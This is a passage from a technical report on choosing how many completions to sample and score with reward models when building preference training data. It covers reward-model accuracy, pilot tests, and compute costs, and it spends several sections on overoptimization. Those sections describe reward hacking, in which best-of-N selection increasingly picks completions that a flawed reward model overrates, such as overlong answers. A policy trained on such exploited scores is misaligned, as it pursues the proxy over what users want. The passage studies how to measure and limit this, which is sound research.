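Even smaller models can work within a narrow domain. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained separate 400-million-parameter models for chat, reasoning and safety, and compared them with a 70B reward model on RewardBench. The small models scored 91.2 against the 70B model's 90.6 on reasoning and 89.3 against 92.8 on safety, but only 78.8 against 89.7 on chat, the domain closest to most preference finetuning. A single small model trained on all three domains averaged 75.6. Pan notes that the comparison isn't like for like, because the small models read both completions together while the official test scores each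 one alone. Reading completions in pairs also increases the compute needed for selection. Picking a winner among 16 completions by knockout takes 15 comparisons, so the model reads 30 completions instead of 16.

### Better preference data

Better training data can raise ρ without increasing the compute needed for scoring. Liu, Zeng and colleagues' new reward model on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for their earlier one on a Llama model of the same size. That 16.7-point difference is far larger than the gains from model size above. Malik and colleagues list the new model first on RewardBench 2, with 84.1.

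The new data consists of 26 million preference pairs, but adding pairs helped little unless they were checked. In a test on an earlier version of the dataset, a model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs was no better than one trained on the small starting set. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70B model.

The quality of the checking mattered too. Filtering by people added 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two completions improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Annotators who also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine and help from language models improved it by 3.2.

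Judging by Razin and colleagues' experiment, data from the policy itself deserves priority. Using the policy's own pairs for half the prompts raised the implied ρ from 0.27 to 0.43, about three quarters of the gain from using them for all prompts. Accuracy on other models' completions barely fell.

A developer who collects such pairs also has to choose how many completions to sample for each label. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze reward models trained on pairs that match the best of N completions with a random one or the worst one. A larger N makes the difference within each pair clearer, but it also concentrates the chosen completions near the top of the quality range and leaves few comparisons in the middle. They recommend a larger N when labels are the main constraint and a smaller N when generation is. They also show that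 the reward model learns to separate two completions more strongly when the sampling distribution produces many completions of intermediate quality between them. A reward model that has to pick the best completion would therefore probably benefit from training data with many good completions that differ slightly in quality.

Changing the training loss would take even less compute, but the evidence on it is mixed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that every variant of one 27B reward model with a modified loss did worse on average than the original. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) reports improvements from a loss that corrects for a bias related to the distance between two completions' internal representations. In its test, reward models selected the best of up to 402 completions per prompt, and a stronger reward model judged the selected completions.

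### Ensembles and generative reward models

Another option is to score every completion with several reward models and average the results. This reduces the errors that the models do not share. Suppose each has ρ = 0.6. If their errors are unrelated, the average of four has ρ = 0.83. If the errors correlate at 0.5, four models reach 0.69, and no number of them can exceed 0.73. Four models of equal size also quadruple the cost of scoring. (A later section covers ensembles as protection against overoptimization.)

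Reward models with a common origin are likely to share errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model's family higher than other reward models do. This bias should mostly cancel when all N completions come from one policy, since it raises all their scores. But it could distort the choice when developers pool completions from several models.

Generative reward models use more compute per score than ordinary ones, but the extra compute can be worthwhile on some tasks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey the direct comparisons and conclude that, on some reasoning tasks, generative reward models typically beat ordinary ones built on the same base model, especially in best-of-N. On mathematics and code, how well they judge answers is closely related to how well the base model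 solves the problems.

A well-trained ordinary reward model can still beat a reasoning model on some tasks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared their 8B reward model with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, set to its highest effort, on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. o3-mini scored higher overall (86.2 to 80.0) and on code (100 to 78.6), but the 8B model scored higher on knowledge (76.6 to 67.5).

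Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements from the same generative reward model improves accuracy only a little, because voting reduces random errors but not the mistakes the model makes consistently. On pairs with a known right answer, a vote over 32 judgements raised the accuracy of J1-Llama-70B from 72.9% to 73.7%. The 8B version improved from 59.2% to 61.9%, which is still far less accurate than a single judgement from the 70B model.

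Widening the grading scale beyond 1 to 5 does not eliminate ties. Malik and colleagues asked generative models to rate completions from 1 to 10, and the models often gave several the same rating. Developers can instead ask the model to compare the leading completions directly. Where throughput matters, Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest cascades in which a model that needs less compute does most of the scoring. With N = 16, for example, an ordinary reward model could score every completion and a generative one could rescore the top four, which cuts the number of generative judgements from 16 to four. The cascade can choose the best completion only if the ordinary model ranks it in the top four.

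### A pilot before buying samples

A developer can estimate ρ for the actual policy and prompts with a few hundred human judgements. For example, the developer could take 300 prompts from the planned training set, sample 16 completions to each from the policy at the planned temperature, and score them all with every candidate reward model. Raters who cannot see the scores would then make two comparisons per prompt.

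**Two random completions.** The share of pairs in which the raters and the reward model agree gives ρ through the formula at the start of this section, rearranged as

$$\rho = \sin\big(\pi\,(\text{agreement} - \tfrac12)\big).$$

Agreement on 70% of pairs gives ρ = 0.59, but with considerable uncertainty.

| Pairs judged, one per prompt | 95% range for ρ at 70% agreement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.79 |
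| 300 | 0.45 to 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 to 0.66 |

Three hundred pairs are enough to tell a useful reward model from a useless one, but not to separate 0.6 from 0.7. Judging one pair from each of many prompts works better than judging many pairs from a few prompts, because judgements on the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together.

Rater errors make ρ look too low. If raters identify the truly better completion in 85% of random pairs, a reward model with ρ = 0.8 will appear to have ρ = 0.71. This can be corrected if two raters judge some of the same pairs. Raters of that quality would agree on about 79% of pairs, which the formula converts to a ρ of 0.79 between the raters. The square root of that ρ is 0.89, and dividing 0.71 by 0.89 recovers the reward model's ρ of 0.8. The correction assumes that the two raters make independent mistakes.

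**The winner among 4 against the winner among 16.** Both winners are chosen from the same set of 16 completions, with the first four as the smaller group. The winners differ on about three quarters of prompts, leaving about 225 comparisons. If the relationship described by ρ = 0.6 holds up to the highest scores, raters should prefer the winner among 16 in roughly 69% of these comparisons. A result near 50% would mean that the reward model cannot distinguish good completions from the very best, whatever its overall ρ.

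A much stronger scorer can replace some of the human judgements. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests reward models by best-of-8 selection on 1,000 held-out prompts, with two public reward models as judges. It reports one reward model's improvement over another as a fraction of the weaker model's gain over random choice. If the weaker model's picks beat random completions by 1.0 points on the judge's scale and the stronger model's picks beat them by 1.3, the improvement is 30%. But a judge may share the mistakes of the reward model it is testing if the two were trained on similar data, so people should still check a sample.

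The last step is the training check from the first section, which compares finetuning on reward-selected completions with finetuning on randomly selected ones. Lambert's companion code sets up this comparison for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The random control is necessary because finetuning a policy on its own text can change its results even without selection, for example by making its format more regular. Both runs reuse the same completions, so the control requires only one more finetuning run. For preference pairs, a suitable control keeps the same pairs but assigns the chosen and rejected labels at random.

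Small differences between the two runs are weak evidence. If both models answer about half of 1,000 test questions correctly, a gap of less than about four percentage points could be due to chance, and results would also vary with the random seed. Repeating each run several times and using the same test questions throughout makes the comparison more reliable.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do about N |
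|---|---|---|
| Agreement on random pairs is near 50% | The reward model cannot order this policy's completions | Do not raise N; improve the reward model, preferably with pairs from this policy |
| Agreement is good, but the winner among 16 is no better than the winner among 4 | The reward model fails near the top | Stay near N = 4, or have a stronger judge rescore the leading few |
| The selected completions are better, but both finetuned models perform alike | The completions differ too little, finetuning does not pick up the difference, or the test is too small | Hold N where it is and enlarge the test; then try harder prompts or preference pairs |
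| The winner among 16 is better, and training on selected completions beats training on random ones | Selection works for this policy | Raise N for as long as the next doubling is worth its cost |

If raters call most random pairs of completions equal, the completions hardly differ in quality, so neither sampling more per prompt nor using a better reward model will help much on those prompts.

An estimate of ρ applies only to the policy and prompts used to measure it. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the most effective reward model differed between policies. Their comparison used reinforcement learning, but training also changes the completions a policy writes. Developers who sample in several rounds should therefore repeat at least the random-pair comparison before each large round of sampling.

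## When more completions make the data worse

The normal model cannot explain overoptimization, in which true quality stops rising or even falls as N grows. A larger sample is more likely to contain an excellent completion, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates, and best-of-N keeps whichever scores higher. Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

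### Errors that shrink the gain and errors that reverse it

Some scoring errors, such as the normally distributed error in the normal model, which is unrelated to quality, only make selection less effective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that with such errors a higher score always means higher expected quality, so a larger N does no harm.

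The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. As N grows, best-of-N increasingly selects for error, and the winner's expected quality falls back toward that of a random completion.

Quality can fall below that level when the feature that inflates the score also makes the completion worse. Length is the standard example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Harmless padding only wastes some of the selection, as noise does. But a large sample may contain answers far longer than any in the reward model's training data, and raters may dislike answers that long. A two-page answer about stale bread could then outscore completion B from the earlier example.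 Gao and colleagues saw trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### A completion that appears once in a hundred

Suppose 1% of the policy's completions are of a kind that the reward model always scores above everything else. The other 99% follow the normal model with ρ = 0.6. The table gives the winner's expected true quality, in standard deviations from the average of the ordinary completions. In one column the overrated completions are of average quality, and in the other they are two standard deviations below average. All figures are calculated.

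| N | Chance that best-of-N picks an overrated completion | Expected quality if these are average | Expected quality if these are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.74 | −0.21 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.22 | −1.51 |

The reward model's flaw hardly matters at N = 4 completions per prompt, but at N = 200 it determines most of the dataset. If the overrated completions are poor, choosing at random would give much better data than the reward model does at N = 200, and the best N is about 10.

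The pilot from the previous section could miss this flaw. Only about 2% of random pairs contain an overrated completion, so agreement with raters falls from 70.5% to 69.1%, too small a change to detect with 300 judgements. Comparing the winner among 4 with the winner among 16 would not reveal the flaw either, because the winner among 16 is still better on average. A developer who plans to use N = 200 has to test at that N. Reading twenty of the winners would be enough here, since about seventeen would share the flaw.

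### Finding the peak with a gold reward model

To find where quality starts to fall, researchers need to know the true quality of many completions, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the *gold* model, as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of completions with it and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Each small model selected the completions it scored highest from the output of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and the gold model scored those selections.

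The gold score rose with N and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where R is the gain in gold score and KL is the divergence of best-of-N from the policy, calculated from N with the formula given earlier. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. They chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted well.

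The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak gain is 1.0, at about 147 completions. Six or seven completions give three quarters of that gain, as do 22,000. On a curve like this, a developer who stops far too early or goes somewhat too far loses little quality, although going too far wastes a lot of compute. The decline is much gentler than in the example of the rare overrated completion.

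Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger N. If β in the invented example were halved, the peak gain would double and the best N would rise to about 24 million, far beyond any practical budget. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore be enough that overoptimization no longer matters in practice.

More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times instead of once did not change it. A larger policy gained less from selection because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

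Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend mainly to completions unlike those in the reward model's training data, since normally distributed noise alone could not produce a fall. Their setup may make reward models look safer than they are. The gold model and the smaller models shared an architecture, so they may share mistakes that would not show up in the gold score. Differences between the labels and what people want would not show up either.

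Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and studied the effect of data more closely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they found the highest gold score at any N up to 8,192. With C comparisons, this peak gain closely followed

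$$a + b\sqrt{\log C}.$$

Doubling the number of comparisons, C, from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √(log C) by less than 3%, so further data of the same kind adds little. For the smallest reward model, log C fitted almost as well as √(log C), but C and √C fitted far worse. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

Their theory also connects the amount of data to N. In an idealized model with independent, normally distributed qualities, the gain is at most

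$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pC)\}},$$

where p is the share of judged completions that are relevant to a given prompt. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N grows roughly as log N, the useful N can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The formula is too idealized to give a developer an actual value of N, but it implies that a reward model trained on few comparisons supports only a small one.

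### When wrong answers have the more extreme scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the rise and fall on individual problems whose answers are either correct or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct completion beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one completion to two helps if a random correct completion usually outscores a random wrong one. In a very large sample, typical scores no longer matter, and the result depends on whether the correct or the wrong completions have the more extreme high scores. These two comparisons give four patterns.

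| Which usually scores higher in a random pair | Which has the highest scores in a very large sample | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls at first, then rises |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises at first, then falls |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls |

If scores in both groups are normally distributed, accuracy rises and then falls when correct completions have the higher average and wrong ones have the larger standard deviation. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with the subscript c for correct and w for wrong. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

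$$N^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a policy, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored 10,000 completions for each pair with six reward models. In about 71% of cases, correct completions had a higher average score but wrong ones had a wider spread, so the normal model predicts an eventual fall.

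Their averages for GSM8K completions by Llama 3 8B Instruct illustrate the formula. With the RAMO reward model, correct completions averaged −2.8 and wrong ones −4.0, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.18, which puts N* at about 22. For the 8B Skywork reward model from the previous section, the same calculation gives about 125. These values are very rough. Reducing the difference between RAMO's two standard deviations by a tenth would raise its N* from 22 to 45. The scores also had shorter upper tails than a normal distribution. In addition, N* marks where the highest scores cross, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks.

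The formula requires knowing which completions are correct, so Yano and colleagues also devised a stopping test that uses only the scores. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores drawn so far and treats the curve with the higher average as the scores of correct completions. Sampling stops if the other curve is wider and the number of completions has reached the estimated N*. The test never stops sampling before 32 completions, because the approximation is poor for small samples.

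The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers for two 8B reward models, one from the Skywork series and one that Malik and colleagues trained.

| Reward model and problems | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 8,192 | Up to 8,192, with the stopping test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, all problems | 33.5% | 36.4% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| Skywork, problems with overoptimization | 15.7% | 16.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
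| Malik and colleagues, all problems | 31.5% | 33.0% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Malik and colleagues, problems with overoptimization | 19.0% | 18.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

Overall accuracy kept rising up to N = 8,192 even though accuracy on some problems collapsed, so an average over a dataset can hide a serious drop in accuracy on part of it. The collapse is partly a result of the grouping, because these problems were selected for having shown overoptimization. Even on these problems, accuracy changed little between 32 and 256 completions. The test saved 28% of the completions with the Skywork model and 32% with the other model, but it prevented only part of the drop.

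The test has limited use for preference data. It does not help a developer who samples 4 or 16 completions per prompt. Completions for open-ended prompts are not simply correct or wrong, and their scores may not form two groups. Yano and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

### Whether another selection rule would do better

If a large N can do harm, best-of-N might be the wrong rule. Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that it is suboptimal for expected true reward and that a more complicated rule does better. Sriraman and Block later reached a result more favorable to best-of-N by using win rate as the measure of success, meaning the probability that the selected completion beats one from the starting policy.

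Sriraman and Block bound how far best-of-N's win rate can fall below any other policy's, using ε, the share of random pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. One part of the bound grows in proportion to Nε, apart from a logarithmic factor, and covers the harm from overrated completions. The other part shrinks as N grows and covers the risk that none of the N completions is as good as what the other policy would write.

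The term Nε appears because best-of-N can make a completion at most N times as likely as it was under the policy. If 1% of the policy's completions have a flaw, then at most 4% of the winners can have it at N = 4, and the exact figure in the earlier example was 3.9%. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no rule that relies on sampling and scoring can do much better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

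The bound is too loose for setting a budget. A reward model with 70% pairwise accuracy has ε = 0.3, so at N = 4, Nε is already 1.2, and a win rate can't fall by more than 1. In the normal model, quality could keep rising indefinitely as N grows with the same accuracy. The difference depends on whether the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

The disagreement with Huang and colleagues comes from whether the goal is win rate or expected reward. A disastrous completion lowers win rate no more than one that loses narrowly, but it can greatly lower expected reward. Win rate is a reasonable goal for tone or general helpfulness. For safety prompts, where a few terrible examples could matter more than many slightly weak ones, expected reward is the better guide, and the case for best-of-N is weaker. However, Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments,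 a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the alternative Huang and colleagues proposed.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to cap N. An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much this can help, although they designed it to test a penalty for uncertainty. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical completions. The network predicts poorly when a completion is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. The penalty takes about as much compute as the score.

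They sampled up to 512 completions per problem from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and measured how often the selected answer was correct. Each cell shows the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
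| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the best result with the penalty is 11.1 points above plain best-of-512. Stopping at the best N without the penalty would recover 7.8 of those points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it would recover 15.6 of 16.8 points. Capping N therefore gives most of the benefit and saves compute, whereas the penalty uses more. But Yu and colleagues needed the correct answers to find the best N. A developer without those answers has to estimate the best N from human judgements, and the penalty reduces the harm from a wrong estimate.

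The last column suggests that the reward model was poor. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most typical completion worked better than using the reward model's scores. The penalty could help less with a stronger reward model. Penalizing unusual completions could also discard good ones, which matters more for creative writing than for school mathematics.

*Soft selection* chooses among the high-scoring completions instead of always taking the top one. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N completions and picking one at random from the top 1/k of them, where k stays fixed as N grows. Their bound on the harm from overrated completions then depends on k but doesn't grow with N.

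In the example with poor overrated completions, a developer could draw 200 and pick at random from the top 20. About two of the 200 would be overrated, so the chance of picking one is about 10%, compared with 87% for best-of-200. The expected quality is about 0.77 standard deviations above average, compared with −1.51 for best-of-200 and 0.64 for best-of-10. Soft selection avoids the drop in quality, but it needs twenty times as many completions as best-of-10 to gain another 0.13 standard deviations. Sriraman and Block likewise expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless a developer needs performance that does not decline with N.

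Another version of soft selection picks each completion with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. Aouad and colleagues tested it alongside best-of-N, and the peak gain again scaled with the square root of log C, so it still depended on the amount of preference data.

*Ensembles* of reward models help when the models make different mistakes. If only one of four models overrates the rare kind of completion, averaging the four scores cuts the excess to a quarter, and taking the lowest score removes it. If all four have learned to reward length, neither method helps much. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues write in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", as one would expect if the models share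 some errors.

A developer who knows the flaw can filter for it directly, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did when they dropped pairs with very unequal lengths. This uses almost no compute, but it catches only flaws that someone has noticed.

### From the selected data to the trained policy

None of the best-of-N measurements in this section involved training a policy on the selected completions. Yu and colleagues, Yano and colleagues, and Sriraman and Block all study selection at answer time, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

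In rejection sampling, a policy that imitated the winners perfectly would produce a flaw as often as it appears among them. In the example, a flaw in 1% of completions before training would rise to 4% with N = 4 and to 87% with N = 200. Real finetuning is imperfect imitation, so the policy may learn less of the flaw. But if the flaw is a simple feature such as length, the policy could learn more of the flaw than of the winners' quality.

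A small N is less safe than it looks when the process is repeated. With perfect imitation and an unchanged reward model, the values of N multiply across rounds, as noted earlier for best-of-2. Four rounds of best-of-4 would raise the flaw's frequency from 1% to 4%, then 15%, 47% and 92%.

Direct evidence that training can pass on a reward model's flaws comes from other training methods. Gao and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning on the small models' scores, and the gold score again rose and then fell. At the same reward-model score, the two methods gave broadly similar gold scores, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. A penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

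DPO can overoptimize even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's completions to human-written answers. As the policy moved away from its starting point, this win rate followed the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. A length correction did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length.

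DPO could amplify a flaw in reward-selected pairs because it keeps widening the margin between chosen and rejected completions instead of only copying the chosen ones. Later sections cover two declines closer to this report's pipeline, one in DPO on best-against-worst pairs at large N and one on the AlignBench benchmark at 16 completions.

Retraining the reward model between rounds on new judgements of the current policy's completions can limit the accumulation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by $\beta\, d \log k$. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same across rounds and that the distances can be summed. It also applies only to the downward bend in the curve, so retraining would not recover the gain lost to ordinary noise.

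## What generating and scoring completions cost

Generating a completion with the policy and scoring it with the reward model both take compute. Counting arithmetic operations gives a quick estimate for each step, but it understates the GPU time that generation takes.

### Counting operations

A language model performs about two floating-point operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Let $P_{\text{pol}}$ and $P_{\text{rm}}$ be the numbers of parameters in the policy and the reward model, and $L_p$ and $L_c$ the lengths of the prompt and a completion in tokens. The policy can process the prompt once and reuse the result for all N completions, while a simple scoring setup reads the prompt again with every completion. For one prompt, the operations are

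$$\text{generation} = 2\,P_{\text{pol}}\,(L_p + N L_c), \qquad \text{scoring} = 2\,P_{\text{rm}}\,N\,(L_p + L_c).$$

Take a policy with 8 billion parameters, a 300-token prompt, 700-token completions and N = 16.

| Step | Operations per prompt | Operations for 60,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, 8B policy | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Scoring, 8B reward model | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Scoring, 70B reward model | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

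Scoring takes about 40% more operations than generation even when the two models are the same size, because the reward model processes the prompt 16 times. With the 70B reward model, scoring takes twelve times as many operations as generation. By this count, generating one more completion and scoring it with the 70B model uses as much compute as generating five or six and scoring them with the 8B model.

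The formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. For an 8B model, attention adds less than 2% to the estimate at 1,000 tokens but about 50% at 30,000. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the parameter count in the formulas should include only the active parameters.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

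A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to load all the model's weights from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), a study of how response-time limits reduce throughput, calculates the resulting speed limit for a 7B model on an A100 GPU. The weights take up 14 GB and the GPU can load about 2,000 GB per second, so it can generate a single completion at no more than about 145 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000 tokens per second.

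Generating many completions at once narrows the gap because each load of the weights is used for all of them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the work for a single completion at one to two operations per byte loaded. An H200 GPU needs about 206 operations per byte before arithmetic limits its speed, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026). With 16-bit weights, reaching that threshold would take about 200 completions at a time if the GPU had to load only the weights.

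It also has to load each completion's *key-value cache*, the stored intermediate results for the tokens so far. For a model built like Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token. When the 200 completions in the example are half written, their caches take up about 17 GB, slightly more than the weights. Even under ideal conditions, a batch of 1,000 would reach only about three quarters of the arithmetic limit.

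Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches because different tokens use different parameters. According to *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by the AI company Aleph Alpha, DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, but a large batch may load nearly all of its 671 billion.

A reward model can read all of a completion's tokens in parallel because the completion already exists, so one load of the weights is enough for a thousand tokens or more. Very short texts are an exception. In simulations for *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate reading and writing chips, reading 64-token sequences depended more on memory bandwidth, so it makes sense to score short completions in batches.

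### Measured speeds

The four pairs of figures below are measured reading and writing speeds for DeepSeek's large models. LMSYS, which hosts the open-source serving system SGLang, published the figures for H100 GPUs in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), for H20s in *Together with SGLang* (2025) and for GB200s in *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). The H200 figures come from Li, Li and colleagues' *SLO-Aware Compute Resource Allocation for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026).

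| Hardware | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GB200 GPU | 26,156 | 13,386 | 2.0 |
| Node of eight H100s | 52,300 | 22,300 | 2.3 |
| Node of H20s | 16,500 | 5,700 | 2.9 |
| Node of eight H200s, at most 20 ms per written token | 28,300 | 1,700 | 17 |

The last ratio is so high because Li and colleagues were serving users who expect text quickly, which limited the batch size. Developers generating training data don't need each completion quickly, so they can use much larger batches, and a ratio of two or three is a better guide. The ratio may still differ for an ordinary 8B model, whose weights and caches are far smaller than DeepSeek's.

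The ratio changes how compute divides between generation and scoring. The next table applies the ratio to the example, assuming reading time is proportional to the number of parameters.

| Time to write a token, relative to reading it | Scoring time with 8B model ÷ generation time | Scoring time with 70B model ÷ generation time | Total with 70B ÷ total with 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (counting operations only) | 1.4 | 12 | 5.5 |
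| 2 | 0.70 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 17 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 1.6 |

With a ratio of 3, scoring with the 8B reward model takes about half as long as generation, while scoring with the 70B model still takes four times as long as generation. When generation is slow, using a large reward model adds relatively little to the total time.

If an H100 reads at 40% of its nominal 16-bit speed and the ratio is 3, generating completions for all 60,000 prompts takes about 22 GPU-hours. Scoring them takes another 11 GPU-hours with the 8B reward model or 93 with the 70B one.

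The 40% is an assumption, and real utilization varies widely. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8-bit matrix multiplication on an H100 reached 59% of the nominal peak for large matrices but only 11% for small ones. 8-bit numbers can raise throughput, but rounding may change some rankings, so it makes sense to compare the reward model's 8-bit and 16-bit choices on a sample first.

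A timed trial on a few hundred prompts gives a better estimate than any of these calculations. It should use the planned hardware, batch size and completion lengths.

### Long reasoning and written judgements

Reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, which increases the compute needed for generation. Suppose each completion has 8,000 tokens, including a 700-token answer at the end, and the reward model reads only the prompt and the answer. Generation then takes more than eleven times as many tokens as the answer alone would, while scoring takes the same amount of compute.

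Scoring takes a larger share of the total time with a generative reward model, because the model writes a judgement as well as reading the completion. Suppose it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 more for each completion. If writing a token takes three times as long as reading one, each judgement takes four times as long as an ordinary score from a model of the same size.

The table gives scoring time divided by generation time for N = 16, again with a ratio of 3. The lengths are invented.

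| Scoring method | 700-token completions | 8,000-token completions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8B | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary 70B | 4.1 | 0.36 |
| Generative 8B | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| Generative 70B | 17 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary 8B for all, then generative 70B for the top four | 4.6 | 0.41 |

A generative 70B reward model would use almost the whole budget when completions are short. Scoring long reasoning with an ordinary 70B reward model adds about a third to the generation time. The true increase is probably smaller, because long completions take longer to generate per token. Their caches fill the GPU's memory, so fewer fit in a batch. In an idealized calculation for an H200, each token of an 8,000-token completion takes about six times as long to generate as a token of a 700-token one.

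If the reward model has to check the reasoning as well as the answer, it processes all 8,000 tokens, and much of this advantage disappears. A vote over 32 judgements, which barely improved the 70B judge mentioned earlier, would take about 24 times as long as a single judgement, even if the model processes the completion only once.

### Sharing the prompt and avoiding padding

Older serving systems reserved one continuous block of memory for each completion's cache, often much more than it needed. PagedAttention, introduced in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the text grows. Completions to the same prompt can share the blocks that hold the prompt. Both changes save memory, so more completions fit in a batch and generation is faster.

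The method raised throughput to two to four times that of earlier systems. Sharing the prompt among parallel completions saved 6% to 10% of cache memory on a dataset of short instructions and 16% to 31% on one of longer conversations. Sharing therefore accounts for only part of the speedup, and it matters more when prompts are long.

Llama 3's developers used PagedAttention for rejection sampling. They also set a maximum completion length and started a completion only when enough memory was free for it to reach that length. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that together these changes more than doubled throughput. A developer who already uses a modern serving system probably gets most of this gain.

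When every prompt includes the same long instructions or worked examples, different prompts can share that part of the cache too. *ChunkAttention* (2024) reports 1.6 and 2.3 times the throughput of vLLM, the PagedAttention software, in two tests with long shared text, and 70% to 90% less cache memory.

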